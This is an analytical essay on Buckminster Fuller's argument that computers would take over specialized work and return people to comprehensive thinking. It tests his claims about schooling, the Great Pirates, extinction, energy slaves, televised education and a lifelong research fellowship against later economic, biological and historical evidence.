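# Buckminster Fuller on computers, automation and the end of human specialization

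## Why Fuller thought specialization was dangerous

Richard Buckminster Fuller (1895–1983) was an American designer, inventor and lecturer, best known for the geodesic dome, a light shell made of triangles that needs no interior supports. Harvard expelled him and he never took a degree. The schooling he valued was a wartime officers' course at the United States Naval Academy, where he learned navigation, ballistics and logistics, and first met people who planned on a planetary scale. After the Second World War he spent much of his time travelling and lecturing, often arguing that modern societies train people too narrowly and that computers would end this by taking over the narrow work.

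Fuller's main statement of that view is a short book, *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth*, which began as an address to town planners. The American Institute of Planners met in Washington in autumn 1967 to discuss the next fifty years, and WAMU, a local radio station, included a statement by Fuller in its series of recordings from the meeting, *The next fifty years* (1968). *Environment and policy* (Ewald, 1968), a volume of the conference papers, dates the meeting to 1–6 October, so the date sometimes given for the address, 16 October, is doubtful. According to the bibliography *Social Sciences Citation Index Entries*, Fuller's text fills pages 341 to 392 of *Environment and Change* (1968), which Ewald also edited. Southern Illinois University Press then published the book (Fuller, 1969).

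Specialization here means confining a person's training and work to one narrow field or task. Fuller used the word more broadly. In the *Operating Manual* he applied it to a bird's wings, the lives of farmers who never saw the ocean, a weaver's craft and a physicist's expertise, and some of his arguments depend on switching between these senses without saying so. Its opposite is comprehensivity, the inborn human drive and ability to understand many things and put them together. Fuller didn't define that word, but C. J. Fearnley (2019), in *A Synopsis of "Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth" by Buckminster Fuller*, takes it to mean understanding the world both broadly and deeply, which requires more than knowing a little about everything.

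The evidence that Fuller called such a person a "comprehensivist" is second-hand. *bucky fuller dymaxion man my hero* (2008), a magazine-style profile on a blog, reports that he used the word for himself, as shorthand for "comprehensive, anticipatory design scientist". *The Buckminster Fuller Annual Memorial Lecture* (Meisen, 1997), a text pieced together from several books, has him say "I became a comprehensivist". In discussing specialization in the *Operating Manual*, he uses "comprehensivity" instead, and in Terkel's *Interview by Studs Terkel* he says he set out to be "purposely comprehensive".

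Fuller's argument rested on a theory of thinking in which the brain stores particular experiences and the mind finds principles that hold across all of them. His usual example, given in *The Wellspring of Reality*, the introduction to *Synergetics* (1975), is the lever, which works in the same ratios whether the bar is wood or steel and whatever the load. He reasoned that someone who meets only one kind of case has little chance of noticing what all the cases share. This is plausible, but it doesn't always hold. Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, arrived at the ideas behind the second law of thermodynamics in 1824 by concentrating on steam engines.

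### Children and schools

Fuller began his case with small children, who are "interested in everything" and make enthusiastic planetarium audiences. If nature had wanted people to be specialists, he wrote, she would have given them one eye with a microscope attached. A bird's wings get in its way when it walks and a fish cannot leave the water, but a person can put on wings or an air supply and take them off afterwards. He argued that schools then spoil this versatility, because teachers treat the child as an empty container for their own knowledge and universities organize themselves for ever finer specialization. Meisen quotes a harsher version, in which every child may start out a genius and end up "degeniused" by adults who fail to recognize the child's faculties. Fuller did not consider this gift rare. Darling (1970), in *R. Buckminster Fuller Is a Verb*, reports that he told a Boston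 audience he was, as far as he knew, "an average man".

Fuller appealed to "modern behavioral science experiments" without naming any, though later work gives him some support. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. Children whom an adult had deliberately taught one function explored less, and found fewer of the others, than children who had received no lesson. The effect was small and involved one toy in one session, but it is consistent with what Fuller described.

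Other findings fit Fuller's view less well. Judy DeLoache and colleagues reported in 2007, from surveys and interviews with 177 parents, that nearly a third of young children had an extremely intense interest in one kind of thing. A child can become absorbed in trains, for example, before starting school. Comprehensivity also takes more than curiosity. A child who loves the planetarium still needs instruction to steer a ship by the stars, as Fuller's own debt to the Naval Academy shows.

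### The Great Pirates

If people start out comprehensive, something must have made them narrow. Fuller answered with a history of the world.

Fuller wrote that most people lived and died on small patches of dry land, ignorant of one another. A few went to sea and discovered that the oceans connect all the lands, and that goods worth nothing in one port could sell for a fortune in another. Fuller called them the Great Pirates, because no law made on land could reach them. To survive, they had to understand navigation, shipbuilding, weather, economics and people, which made them "the antithesis of specialists". Only bright people could displace them, so in each land the Pirate made the strongest man king and told him what to do with clever youths. The king was to make one the Royal Historian and another the Royal Treasurer, and give each a tutor, examinations and a good living. Each had to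 keep to his own work or be beheaded, while the king alone oversaw everyone's affairs on the Pirate's behalf.

According to Fuller, this is how schools began, and it is why he called specialization "only a fancy form of slavery". Experts accept it because it brings them status and lifelong security. The Pirates eventually became specialists too. In the First World War their scientists moved into radio, alloys and chemistry, which the Pirates could not judge with their own senses. This left the Pirates expert only in making money, until the crash of 1929 destroyed them.

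No documents support this history. Fuller explained the gap by saying that the Pirates worked in secret, so little is known of them. This treats missing evidence as a sign that the account is true, which makes it impossible to disprove. The account also fits the historical record poorly, since Mesopotamian scribes were running schools around four thousand years ago, long before anyone commanded the world's oceans. Fuller also changed the story to suit the occasion. *Buckminster Fuller on global resources* (Dahlen, 1972) records a University of Minnesota lecture in which there are no pirates and a strongman king invents specialization by himself. The king spares one man because he knows the enemy's language, another because he makes good swords and a third because he can keep accounts. The audience laughed when Fuller said that the king later granted his cleverest subjects tenure.

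Fuller told his readers that he was "not being facetious", though the pirate story reads like a parable. Fearnley advises reading through the "mythologizing and storytelling" to the ideas underneath. In a later essay, *The Comprehensive Thinking of R. Buckminster Fuller* (2020), he compares the stories to fairy tales and admits that the book contains plain factual errors. Read this way, the pirate story makes a reasonable point about power, that a ruler is safer when each expert sees one piece and only the ruler sees the whole. The American atomic bomb project worked partly on that principle, since its military head, Leslie Groves, restricted what each scientist could know about the others' work. But those scientists had already become specialists for other reasons.

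Economists have two well-known accounts of those reasons, and neither requires anyone to impose specialization deliberately. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop in which ten men, each doing one to three of the steps, made some 48,000 pins a day. An untrained man working alone might not have made twenty. Smith credited the difference to practice, to the time saved by not switching tasks, and to the machines that people devise once a job is simple enough. Gains that large will spread specialization whether or not a king orders it. Smith also warned that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations becomes about as stupid and ignorant as a human being can be, which is close to Fuller's own complaint.

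Smith's account explains specialization in pin-making better than in physics. The economist Benjamin Jones gives a better explanation for scientists and inventors in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Each generation of researchers inherits more knowledge than the last and has to learn some of it before adding anything new. They can study for longer, or master a smaller share and work in teams with people who have mastered the rest. Jones found signs of both in data on American inventors. Over time, inventors were older at their first invention, more specialized, and more reliant on teamwork.

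Fuller himself asked why there are no more Leonardos. He blamed the pirates, who had taken such men to sea and hidden them from history, and he insisted that "it is a mistake to think we cannot" have them today. If Jones is right, the obstacle is the amount there is to learn, and abolishing every narrow school would not remove it. Jones's account still partly supports Fuller, because it treats the loss of range as a drawback for individuals, and anything that reduced the burden of learning would change the tradeoff.

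### Extinction

Fuller also thought specialization could be fatal. He wrote that about ten years earlier, two scientists had presented papers in separate parts of a congress of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Philadelphia. An anthropologist had examined all the known extinct human tribes, and a biologist all the known extinct species. Neither knew of the other's work. Someone happened to put the papers together and found that both gave over-specialization as the cause of extinction.

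Fuller gave no author, title or exact year for either paper, so neither can be identified from his account. The claim as he reported it is also hard to believe, because biologists know most extinct species only from fossils and often cannot tell what killed them. He was no more cautious later in *The Wellspring of Reality*, where he omits the congress and presents the claim about "all the known cases of biological extinction" as a discovery of advancing science, again without a reference.

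To show how specialization becomes dangerous, Fuller told a story about an unnamed species of bird. The birds fed on tiny marine life that collected in coastal marshes. As the polar ice grew, the water level in the marshes fell, and only birds with long beaks could reach the food. The others starved. The survivors bred with one another, each generation had longer beaks, and the birds seemed to prosper. Then the marsh caught fire. The birds burned to death because their beaks had become too heavy for them to fly and they were too slow to escape on foot.

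Fuller reasoned that small disturbances are common and large ones rare, so a species can spend a long time adapting ever more closely to ordinary conditions, losing abilities it does not seem to need, until a rare event makes one of them necessary. This argument is sound, but he confused it with a different problem by adding the example of racehorses, whose breeders mate fast horses with fast horses and lose "general adaptability". Inbreeding reduces a population's genetic variety, while specialization limits a species to a narrow diet or habitat, and a species can have either problem without the other.

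Biologists now give a mixed verdict on whether specialization leads to extinction. In a 2012 study of fossil marine animals across 500 million years, Paul Harnik and colleagues found that geographic range had the most influence on which groups died out, followed by breadth of habitat, while local abundance mattered little. So specialists do run a higher risk, but a small geographic range is more dangerous than a narrow habitat. In *Is Specialization an Evolutionary Dead End?* (2016), Emily Day and colleagues examined ten family trees of plants and animals in which specialists had arisen several times. In two of them, specialization went with poorer long-term prospects. In most of the others, they could not distinguish the pattern from one in which specialization made no difference. Some extinctions also have little to do with specialization. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon, which had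 numbered in the billions across eastern North America.

Fuller's inference from birds to people is weaker than the biology. Every surviving bird in his marsh had the same kind of beak and could not change it. A society of specialists has thousands of different skills, so if one trade becomes useless, the rest carry on. People can also retrain, as Fuller implied when he wrote that they take their wings off after use. Some specialists exist to deal with rare, large events. The marsh would still have burned if its birds had been versatile, but a fire brigade might have saved it. The main objection to Fuller's case is that a society can be adaptable even when its members are specialized, and the bird story does not address this.

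### Whitehead's dilemma

Fuller had published a better answer eight years before the Washington address, in *The Comprehensive Man* (1959), a revised talk to architecture teachers at the University of Oregon. Society can respond to a danger only if someone notices it, understands it and can send help, and Fuller argued that modern education was steadily removing the people able to do this.

Fuller credited the argument to the English philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. In Fuller's account, graduate schools multiply and select the most promising students for careers as experts, who become brilliant but remote from everyday affairs. The people the schools pass over have to run those affairs and combine what the experts discover. However brave or charming these people are, they cannot keep up with the experts' growing knowledge. Eventually they cannot see what the discoveries would add up to,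 and society stalls "in the face of magnificent potential". Fuller named this "Whitehead's dilemma" and suspected that it had already arrived. Scientists were worrying about the lethal uses of their own findings. The world's resources, as people then used them, could serve about forty per cent of humanity, though he believed that better design could make the same tonnage serve everyone.

The argument is consistent with nearly all of the objection. A society can have many kinds of specialists, all of them excellent, and still fail because no one understands enough of the parts, so its adaptability depends on the people who can integrate them.

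Fuller gave no title for Whitehead's statement and dated it before the First World War. The closest passage is later, in *Science and the Modern World* (1925). Whitehead wrote that each profession makes progress "in its own groove", and that the leading minds see one set of circumstances or another but never both together. Coordination is left to people who "lack either the force or the character to succeed in some definite career". The central dilemma is therefore Whitehead's, but the graduate schools, the stars and the final stalemate are not in that passage and look like Fuller's additions. Whitehead also anticipated the worry behind Fuller's long-beaked bird. He observed that conditions now change within a single lifetime, so "the fixed person for the fixed duties" will become "a public danger". His conclusion was milder than Fuller's. He accepted that effective knowledge is professional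 knowledge and hoped to balance it with an education in art and in the appreciation of concrete things.

The severity of the dilemma depends on two assumptions. The first is that specialist careers take the ablest people and leave the rest to coordinate. Neither man offered evidence for this, and Fuller himself listed exceptions, among them architecture, international law and military logistics, where schools still picked strong students for integrating work. The second is that integration cannot itself be a specialty. Smith thought it could, and described philosophers as people whose trade is to observe everything and who can therefore combine "the most distant and dissimilar objects".

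Specialists also do some of the combining themselves. Fuller told of biologists, chemists and physicists who met in Washington for war work at the start of the Second World War and found that they were all studying the same atoms, molecules and cells. He wrote that this produced the biochemist and the biophysicist, and he took them as proof that evolution was leading specialists back to breadth. His dates are off, since the *Biochemical Journal* first appeared in 1906. Biochemistry has also become a specialty in its own right, with its own subfields. Researchers can evidently combine neighbouring fields, but this tends to produce a new kind of expert rather than a comprehensive thinker.

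Fuller's worry holds up better when the gap between fields is wider. In *The Wellspring of Reality*, one man discovers how to release the energy of the atom, and another, on a politician's orders, uses the published data to make a bomb. This is poor history. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, urged the American government to act on the possibility of a bomb, and in July 1945 he petitioned the president against using it on Japan without first offering terms. He understood the physics and much of the politics but had no authority to act on that combined knowledge, and broader education alone would not have solved that problem.

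In 1959 Fuller hoped only that architecture schools might offer a way out of the dilemma by training a few unusually able integrators. By the time he spoke in Washington, he expected the computer to push everyone toward becoming integrators.

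## The computer as "superspecialist": the argument step by step

The prediction about computers takes up only a few lines of the *Operating Manual*. In the third chapter Fuller presented the computer as evolution's "antibody" to the extinction that he thought specialization would bring. His reasons lie scattered through the book, mostly in the seventh and eighth chapters, where he discussed tools and the work that would remain for people. Put in order, they make this argument:

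1. People can move every specialized function of the body or brain into a tool. "All tools are externalizations of originally integral functions."
2. The computer is "an imitation human brain" that does narrow tasks faster than a person, without tiring, and in heat or cold that would kill one.
3. Computers will therefore displace people "altogether" as specialists.
4. Only the mind finds general principles, and "humans alone can foresee, integrate, and anticipate" the new tasks that automated machinery should do.
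5. People have comprehensivity from birth.

Fuller concluded that computers are forcing people to "reestablish, employ, and enjoy" the comprehensivity they started with.

### From cupped hands to computers

Fuller began his account of tools with the cup. A person can lift water to the mouth by hand, but a cup also lets him carry it on a hunt, and a better cup holds liquids too hot or corrosive for skin. The cup applies the same principle as the hand in a wider range of conditions. Fuller saw the computer in the same way. Writing, dictionaries and books already stored information outside the head, so he thought the computer was new only in its capacity, speed and endurance. His one example of its work is sorting by colour. It can keep "picking out the pink from the blue" day and night, faster than any person could sustain, so he called it a "superspecialist".

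In Fuller's view, human specialization is temporary. People do a job with their hands or brains until they have learned from repeated experience how to build a tool for it, and then they pass the job to the tool. Other animals cannot do this because their tools are parts of their bodies. Architectural Forum (1972) reported that Fuller was still drawing this contrast three years after the book.

Fuller's rule that every tool began as a function of the body does not show that every function will become a tool. The rule also has exceptions, since no part of the body turns like a wheel. Fuller came closer to the claim his argument needs when he wrote that people externalize "each" of their specialized functions, but he was generalizing from past inventions to all future ones.

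Fuller also knew that a tool can beat an organ in one respect and fall far behind it in others. In *Pirated transcription of interview videotaped by raindance Corporation*, a conversation from around the first Earth Day in 1970, he called the camera "pretty crude" compared with his own eye and said it would have to rebuild and improve itself for seventy years to come close. The same caution applies when comparing tools with experts. A pathologist sorts cells partly by colour, but also notices when a sample has spoiled, orders a different test and answers for the diagnosis.

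Fuller could reply that engineers can automate a pathologist's job one task at a time, without building a mechanical pathologist, and that what remains will be judgment and integration, which he did not count as specialist work. This is a reasonable picture of how automation proceeds, but it makes "altogether" nearly true by definition, because any work people still do no longer counts as specialized.

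### Energy slaves

In Fuller's account, engines had already taken over work from muscles, as computers would from brains. While he was a consultant to *Fortune* magazine between 1938 and 1940, he tried to measure how much of this work engines had taken over. He went over the calculation again in *Everything I Know*, 42 hours of lectures he gave in January 1975.

Fuller began with army tests of how much work a fit twenty-year-old could do in a day by climbing with a pack, and used the result to calculate one man's work for a year. He then added up the energy that the American economy drew from water power, fuel and food. He counted only 5 per cent of the total, because he reckoned that inefficient engines and bad design wasted the rest. According to the transcript from the Buckminster Fuller Institute, he divided that 5 per cent by one man's yearly work and got 39 "energy slaves" for each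 American, or nearly 200 for a family of five. When he excluded the energy used to prepare for war, about 100 were left for each family.

The name came from a comparison with 1810, when by his figures the United States had a million families and a million human slaves, although few families owned any. Fuller argued that inanimate power had multiplied the work done for a household about a hundredfold and removed the need to treat a person as a "muscle machine".

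The number is much less certain than it looks. If the economy had turned 10 per cent of its energy into useful work, each American would have had 78 energy slaves. Fuller was sometimes careless with his evidence of waste too. He multiplied two million cars waiting at red lights by 100 horsepower to get 200 million horses "jumping up and down and going nowhere", though an idling engine produces only a small fraction of its full power. His forecasting was as bold. He took three estimates of the share of humanity with 100 energy slaves per family, the latest for 1951, and drew a curve that reached everyone in 2000. By the World Bank's measure, more than a quarter of the world's people still lived in extreme poverty that year.

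The general trend is clear, however, and it creates a difficulty for Fuller. Machines took over most heavy labour between 1810 and 1940, but people who no longer dug or hauled moved into other narrow work instead of becoming comprehensive. Fuller himself wrote in the *Operating Manual* that society in 1929 consisted "almost entirely of specialized slaves" in offices, laboratories, management, crafts and farming.

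He had a good answer available, which is that engines replace muscle and leave brain work open to the people they displace, whereas computers also take over narrow brain work. Displaced workers can then no longer turn to that work. If that is right, the history of engines is a poor guide to what computers will do. But the answer works only if computers take over all narrow work and some other kind of work remains that they cannot do.

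### Brain and mind

Fuller thought such work would remain because, in his view, computers imitate only the brain, and people also have minds. He explained the difference most fully in a 1973 talk. He said the brain only records single experiences, while the mind discovers relationships between them that no single experience reveals. He believed that other animals have brains but that nobody had found a mind in any of them.

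His example was Isaac Newton's work on gravity. Newton supposed that a moving body keeps to a straight line unless something acts on it. He worked out the line the moon would follow if the Earth suddenly vanished, and compared it with the moon's actual path to see how far the moon "falls" toward the Earth. From this and Galileo's results on falling bodies, he derived the law that the pull between two masses depends on their product and becomes four times as strong when the distance halves. An observer could not discover this law by studying the Earth alone or the moon alone.

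Fuller was imprecise when he said that the moon's fall "exactly agreed" with Galileo's observations. The moon accelerates toward the Earth at about 1/3,600 the rate of a dropped stone. That ratio is the evidence for the inverse-square law of gravity, since the moon is about sixty times as far from the Earth's centre as the stone is, and sixty squared is 3,600. The correction helps his case, because the relationship is even harder to see in the separate facts than he suggested.

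Fuller said that to use a principle, a person has to come back to particulars and design an actual tool. In the same talk he described the pilot of a Boeing 747. When the instruments show that an engine is overheating, the pilot has a control for dealing with it. Sometimes they show a problem for which no control exists, and the pilot saves the aircraft by understanding the principles involved. Fuller was using the pilot to explain humanity's role in the universe, but the example is also his clearest illustration of what a person adds to an automated system.

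The *Operating Manual* itself makes the boundary between mind and computer less firm than this suggests. In the fifth chapter Fuller described thinking as the dismissal of irrelevancies. The thinker starts with the whole universe, divides it in two, discards the half that cannot contain the answer and repeats the process, as in a game of Twenty Questions. Fuller added that a computer follows the same strategy. He then defined comprehension as identifying the relationships among all the items in a problem. N items have (N² − N)/2 such relationships, so ten items have 45, which a computer can list all at once. Deciding which ten items belong in the problem is much harder, and the formula does not help with that.

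Computers soon began to find general laws as well. In the late 1970s Pat Langley, a computer scientist, wrote a program called BACON that searched tables of measurements for constant relationships. BACON recovered Kepler's third law, which links the planets' orbital periods to their distances from the sun, when it was given those two sets of figures. No single planet's figures contain that law, so by Fuller's definition the program had done something only a mind can do.

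Doubts like Fuller's were widespread. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that most people were convinced computers could not really think. He added that even the engineers who built the first computers had regarded them as machines for mindless calculation. Minsky replied that just because we cannot yet explain creative thought, we have no reason to believe that nobody ever will.

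In Fuller's defence, Langley had chosen the question and supplied the right columns of numbers, whereas Newton had to see that the moon and a falling stone belonged to the same problem. Fuller's claim that only people can "foresee" new tasks is mainly about this earlier step of choosing and framing the problem, and it was accurate for the computers of 1969. But he treated a limitation of those computers as a permanent feature of the universe. If computers learn to choose problems and combine fields, as AI systems have begun to do, his argument gives no reason to expect that people who lose narrow work will find broad work.

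### Evolution without a planner

Fuller did not think anyone had to intend the change. He thought large changes in society, like digestion, happen whatever people think they are doing. He reminded his listeners that none of them was consciously sending the fish and potato from lunch to various glands to make hair or skin, and that none knew how they had grown from 7 pounds to 170. All of this, he wrote, is automated and always has been. He had used the word the same way earlier, according to Design at Southern Illinois University's *March 1965 Buckminster Fuller Lecture Notes*, taken by someone who attended. There he said "Man is all automated" and reserved the word "design" for the few things people do consciously.

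The early history of the computer fits this only in part. Fuller wrote that the computer appeared when humanity was already heading for extinction "by 1946". In February 1946 the United States Army unveiled ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, which it had paid for to calculate the paths of artillery shells. ENIAC could calculate a path in about thirty seconds, while a person with a desk calculator needed about twenty hours. The Army knew what it wanted and got it, but nobody planned the wider effect on work. Such unintended effects are common, and they give no grounds for Fuller's belief that evolution had a purpose, which he expressed when he told the Raindance interviewers that nature was trying to make man a success "despite himself".

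Fuller's belief in an unplanned rescue seems to conflict with his calls to action, because if evolution will restore people's breadth anyway, they have little need to be urged toward it. He compared humanity to a chick in its egg. The food inside runs out just as the chick grows strong enough to leave, and it breaks the shell by accident while pecking for more. After that it has to feed itself. In Fuller's view, evolution likewise brings humanity to the point of change, and people then have to use their minds or perish.

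Fearnley (2020), in *Comprehensively Commanded Automation*, finds the same double meaning in the title of Fuller's third chapter, that people live under automatic processes they do not control and also take command by designing things. Fearnley judges that Fuller was basically right, since computers now routinely track goods and run production. This confirms that computers took over many tasks, but not that the people who used to do them became comprehensive.

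Over the years, Fuller changed the claim's emphasis more than its substance. In the 1959 talk to architecture teachers, he complained that schools were turning talented students into "drafting machines". He said automation would make their functions obsolete, just as guided missiles were making pilots obsolete. He expected machines to take over narrow work, but did not yet say that this would make anyone a generalist. The *Operating Manual* added the computer and the claim that it would force everyone back to comprehensivity.

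Fuller did not mention computers in the 1973 talk. He said that workers organize themselves so as not to be "supplanted by machines", and that professors will not yield because they are only specialists. He still expected a return to "complete integration", but said people would get there by learning a few general principles, which he warned would be a very severe change in education. Two years later, in the ninth session of the 1975 lectures, he described a contest between a bloody struggle for power and a "design revolution" of the mind, with the outcome "touch and go", according to the Buckminster Fuller Institute transcript. This was not a reversal, since the *Operating Manual* had also warned of possible failure, but he had begun to speak less of what machines would force people to do and more of what people would have to learn and choose.

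### Losing a job and gaining breadth

Even if computers take over all narrow work, the people who did it will not become broad thinkers merely by losing it. ENIAC ended the specialty of calculating shell paths by hand but created a new one in programming, and some of the women who had done the calculations became its first programmers.

In a larger example, AT&T replaced many of its American telephone operators with mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, traces what happened to the women affected. Ten years after their city switched over, women who had been operators before the change were more likely to have stopped working or to be in lower-paid occupations. Younger women who would once have become operators mostly found jobs as clerks or in services such as restaurants. Neither group had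 moved into work that required more integration than operating a switchboard.

Fuller would say that people are born with comprehensivity and that narrow jobs suppress it, so it should return once people no longer have those jobs or need to hold one. This is more plausible for curiosity than for competence, which takes years of learning. Fuller seems to have partly accepted this, because in the last chapter of the *Operating Manual* he calls for an "enormous educational task" to be completed in a hurry, which would be unnecessary if losing their jobs to computers were enough to make people comprehensive. On a more modest reading, the computer removes one obstacle to breadth, but people still have to be taught.

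There is also reason to doubt that machines would displace people completely, even if they became better at everything. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, pointed this out in 1960, using the idea of comparative advantage from trade theory. Suppose that in an hour a computer can process 1,000 invoices or draft 100 letters, while a clerk can process 10 invoices or draft 5 letters. The computer is faster at both, but in the time it takes to draft one letter it could process 10 invoices, while the clerk could process only 2. If the clerk spends the hour drafting letters that the computer would otherwise have drafted, the computer can process 50 more invoices, five times as many as the clerk could have processed. An employer who is short of computer time therefore gains by keeping the clerk on letters.

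This argument depends on computer time being scarce, a limit that helps Fuller. Where another machine costs almost nothing and runs all night, the clerk's hour may be worth less than the clerk needs to live on, which would effectively eliminate the job. Fuller could even adopt the reasoning himself, because people whose relative strength is integrating would move toward that work even if machines were better at it. But not everyone necessarily has that strength. Some people's relative advantage might be in cutting hair or calming frightened patients, and by the same reasoning they should specialize in that.

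### Cheaper coordination

Computers also carry messages, keep records and schedule work, which may push people toward narrower jobs. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy set out the reasoning in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). They argued that specialization is often limited by the cost of coordination rather than the size of the market. When more people divide a job, each does a smaller part and does it better, but the parts are harder to fit together. People misunderstand one another, hold up each other's work or pursue their own interests. Specialization stops where the gain from adding another specialist no longer covers the added cost of coordination.

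A simple version shows what happens when coordination becomes cheaper. Let *n* specialists share the work equally, so that each does 1/*n* of the tasks. Suppose the benefit per person is *A*√*n*, which grows more slowly as the team gets larger, and the coordination cost per person is *cn*. Net output per person is then

*A*√*n* − *cn*,

and it is greatest when *n* = (*A*/2*c*)². If computers cut the coordination cost *c* in half, the best team becomes four times as large and each member's share of the tasks falls to a quarter of what it was. The exact numbers depend on the formula, but the direction does not: cheaper coordination makes narrower jobs worthwhile. In Becker and Murphy's account growing knowledge has the same effect, because it increases what people gain by specializing.

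Fuller could fairly respond that every specialist in the model is a person, while he expected computers to do the specialists' tasks as well as carry their messages. Once they do, the team may consist of many programs and one person who directs them, and easier coordination makes that person's job simpler. This is close to what he meant by "comprehensively commanded" automation. Computers can have both effects at once, and we can't tell from theory alone which is larger.

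The response still leaves too few jobs overseeing the work. If computers replaced the king's experts in the story of the Great Pirates, the kingdom would need no more overseers than before. Fuller promised comprehensivity to everyone, but a team of one director and a thousand programs would employ only one comprehensivist.

### The wartime scientists

Fuller's only example of specialists turning back toward breadth was the wartime meeting of scientists in Washington. Its history is faulty, and it is also weak evidence about computers because no machine had taken these scientists' jobs. In Fuller's telling, powerful new instruments let each group see into the others' fields, which gave them more to do. He wrote that they "were forced to" adopt names like biochemist, but a shared subject drew them together.

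The example does support a smaller claim, that better tools can help a researcher cross from one field into another. A computer later helped the chemist John Kendrew do this. In the late 1950s he worked out the structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, by passing X-rays through its crystals. His team at Cambridge used an early computer, EDSAC, for repetitive calculations that would have taken far too long by hand. Kendrew was a chemist using a method from physics to answer a question in biology, much as Fuller hoped people would. Structural biology, the field that grew from this work, now has its own journals and training, and many of its researchers spend their careers on a single family of proteins.

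## What people freed from specialized work were meant to do

Fuller wanted society to pay displaced specialists to study, do research or simply think, and did not expect them to find new jobs as generalists. With this support, it would not matter that an automated economy needs few directors. He described the schooling first and the income later, and he was least clear about who would be in charge.

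### Education by television

The first job Fuller proposed to automate was the professor's, in a lecture on 22 April 1961 to the committee planning Southern Illinois University's Edwardsville campus. The university's press published the lecture as a short book, *Education Automation: Freeing the Scholar to Return to His Studies* (Fuller, 1962).

Fuller thought that giving the same lectures every year deadened people who should be doing research. He proposed filming the most respected authority on a subject giving a single lecture to an audience of experts, bright children and untrained adults. The department would then spend months or years improving the film. In a passage reprinted in The Marginalian's *Buckminster Fuller Presages Online Education*, he allowed for a different narrator if the professor had "poor speaking habits or false teeth". Any child could then switch on a television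 and learn relativity from a film that the leading authority had approved.

The films would go into large libraries, and "two-way TV" would let each household call up the one it wanted. Fuller expected most pupils to study at home until graduate school and to use school buildings mainly for company. "No two people have the same appetite at the same time," he said, so he saw no sense in teaching a roomful of pupils the same thing at once. A learner could follow a question from one field into another without waiting for a scheduled lesson.

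In *Buckminster Fuller and the Open Educational Resources Movement* (2010), Fearnley, blogging as cjf, recognized this plan in the free courses that MIT had put online. He worked through linear algebra with all the homework and two and a half final exams, but only watched the biology lectures because he just wanted an overview. That is close to what Fuller had in mind, though Fearnley was already keen to learn. *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), by Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente, examined six years of online courses from MIT and Harvard. About half the people who registered never opened the course, and in the final year of the data only about 3 per cent finished. Completion is an unfair measure for people who only want to browse, but the number who never opened the course suggests that access alone does not get most people studying.

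Audrey Watters, on her site Hack Education, objected that Fuller reduced teaching to delivering content and left out discussion and tutoring. He left them out because he thought children are born with all their abilities and schooling mostly dulls them. If so, a learner needs little more than good information. But without discussion or tutoring, no one notices when a viewer misunderstands a film, and someone connecting two fields for the first time is especially likely to get one of them wrong.

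### A lifelong income

In the same lecture Fuller said that society would have to pay people to go to school and stay there. Industry would no longer need their labour, but it would still need them as "regenerative consumers", since automated factories have to sell to someone. By the time of the *Operating Manual* he had turned this into a "life fellowship in research and development or in just simple thinking" for everyone who was or became unemployed.

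Fuller supported a guaranteed income for moral and practical reasons. He disliked the phrase "earning a living" because it implies that people have no right to live until they have earned it. He also thought that unions were delaying automation because their members feared for their wages, and that a guaranteed income would remove that fear.

His precedent was the GI Bill, the law that paid for American veterans of the Second World War to study. As he told it, several million healthy young people came out of the forces to find that wartime automation had left few jobs. Society could hardly call them unfit, so it sent them all to school and called the money a reward for service, sparing them the shame of a handout. He said the knowledge they gained then produced "the greatest prosperity humanity has ever known".

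Much of this is wrong. Congress passed the bill in June 1944, before the war ended, and American unemployment stayed near 4 per cent from 1946 to 1948. About half of the veterans used the education and training benefits, and only 2.2 million of them went to college. Still, Marcus Stanley estimated in *College Education and the Midcentury GI Bills* (2003) that the bill and its Korean War successor raised college attainment among men born between 1921 and 1933 by 15 to 20 per cent, with most of the gain among veterans from better-off families.

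The GI Bill is a weaker precedent for comprehensivity. It paid for a few years of study, after which veterans had to find work, and many trained for specialized work as engineers, accountants and teachers. It therefore gives little idea of what people would do if they had an income for life and didn't need a profession.

Fuller guessed that many people would start by going fishing. He did not mind, because fishing gives people time to think clearly and to remember the curiosities they gave up when they were young. In a later version, which Scott Carrier reports in *Artifacts of Buckminster Fuller*, Fuller imagined some of them then asking what needed doing that nobody else was doing.

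Eva Vivalt and colleagues tested something similar on a much smaller scale in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). They followed 1,000 Americans on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group who received $50 a month, and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Education and training did not rise overall, although younger recipients may have studied more. It is hard to tell whether recipients would have moved on from leisure to research, because they knew the money would stop.

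### One breakthrough in 100,000

Fuller's plan didn't depend on most fellows achieving anything. He wrote that one in every 100,000 would probably make a breakthrough that more than paid for the other 99,999.

Suppose each fellow receives $20,000 a year in today's money. That is roughly $2,200 in 1969 prices, somewhat above that year's poverty line for a person living alone. The cost of 100,000 fellowships is then

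100,000 × $20,000 = $2 billion a year.

If the group makes one breakthrough every year, each has to be worth $2 billion. But Fuller gave no time limit, and the fellowships are for life. If the group makes only one in forty years, it has to be worth $80 billion, and more once we account for the delay.

An average of about 2.8 million Americans were unemployed at any given time in 1969. Fellowships for all of them would have cost $56 billion a year in today's money and, at Fuller's ratio, produced 28 breakthroughs. The actual cost would have been much higher, because most people who lost a job in 1969 found another within weeks. Several times as many were therefore out of work at some point in the year, and each would have qualified for life. People in dull jobs would also have had a good reason to become unemployed, whether or not a machine could replace them.

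Fuller gave no evidence for the ratio and did not always use the same one. Postcard from Utopia reprints a 1970 passage from *New York* magazine in which he put it at one person in ten thousand and called this "a fact today". At that ratio, a yearly breakthrough would need to be worth only $200 million. In Carrier's version, one inventor supports the next thousand people, "or even 100,000". The figures vary a hundredfold, so they look like illustrations rather than estimates.

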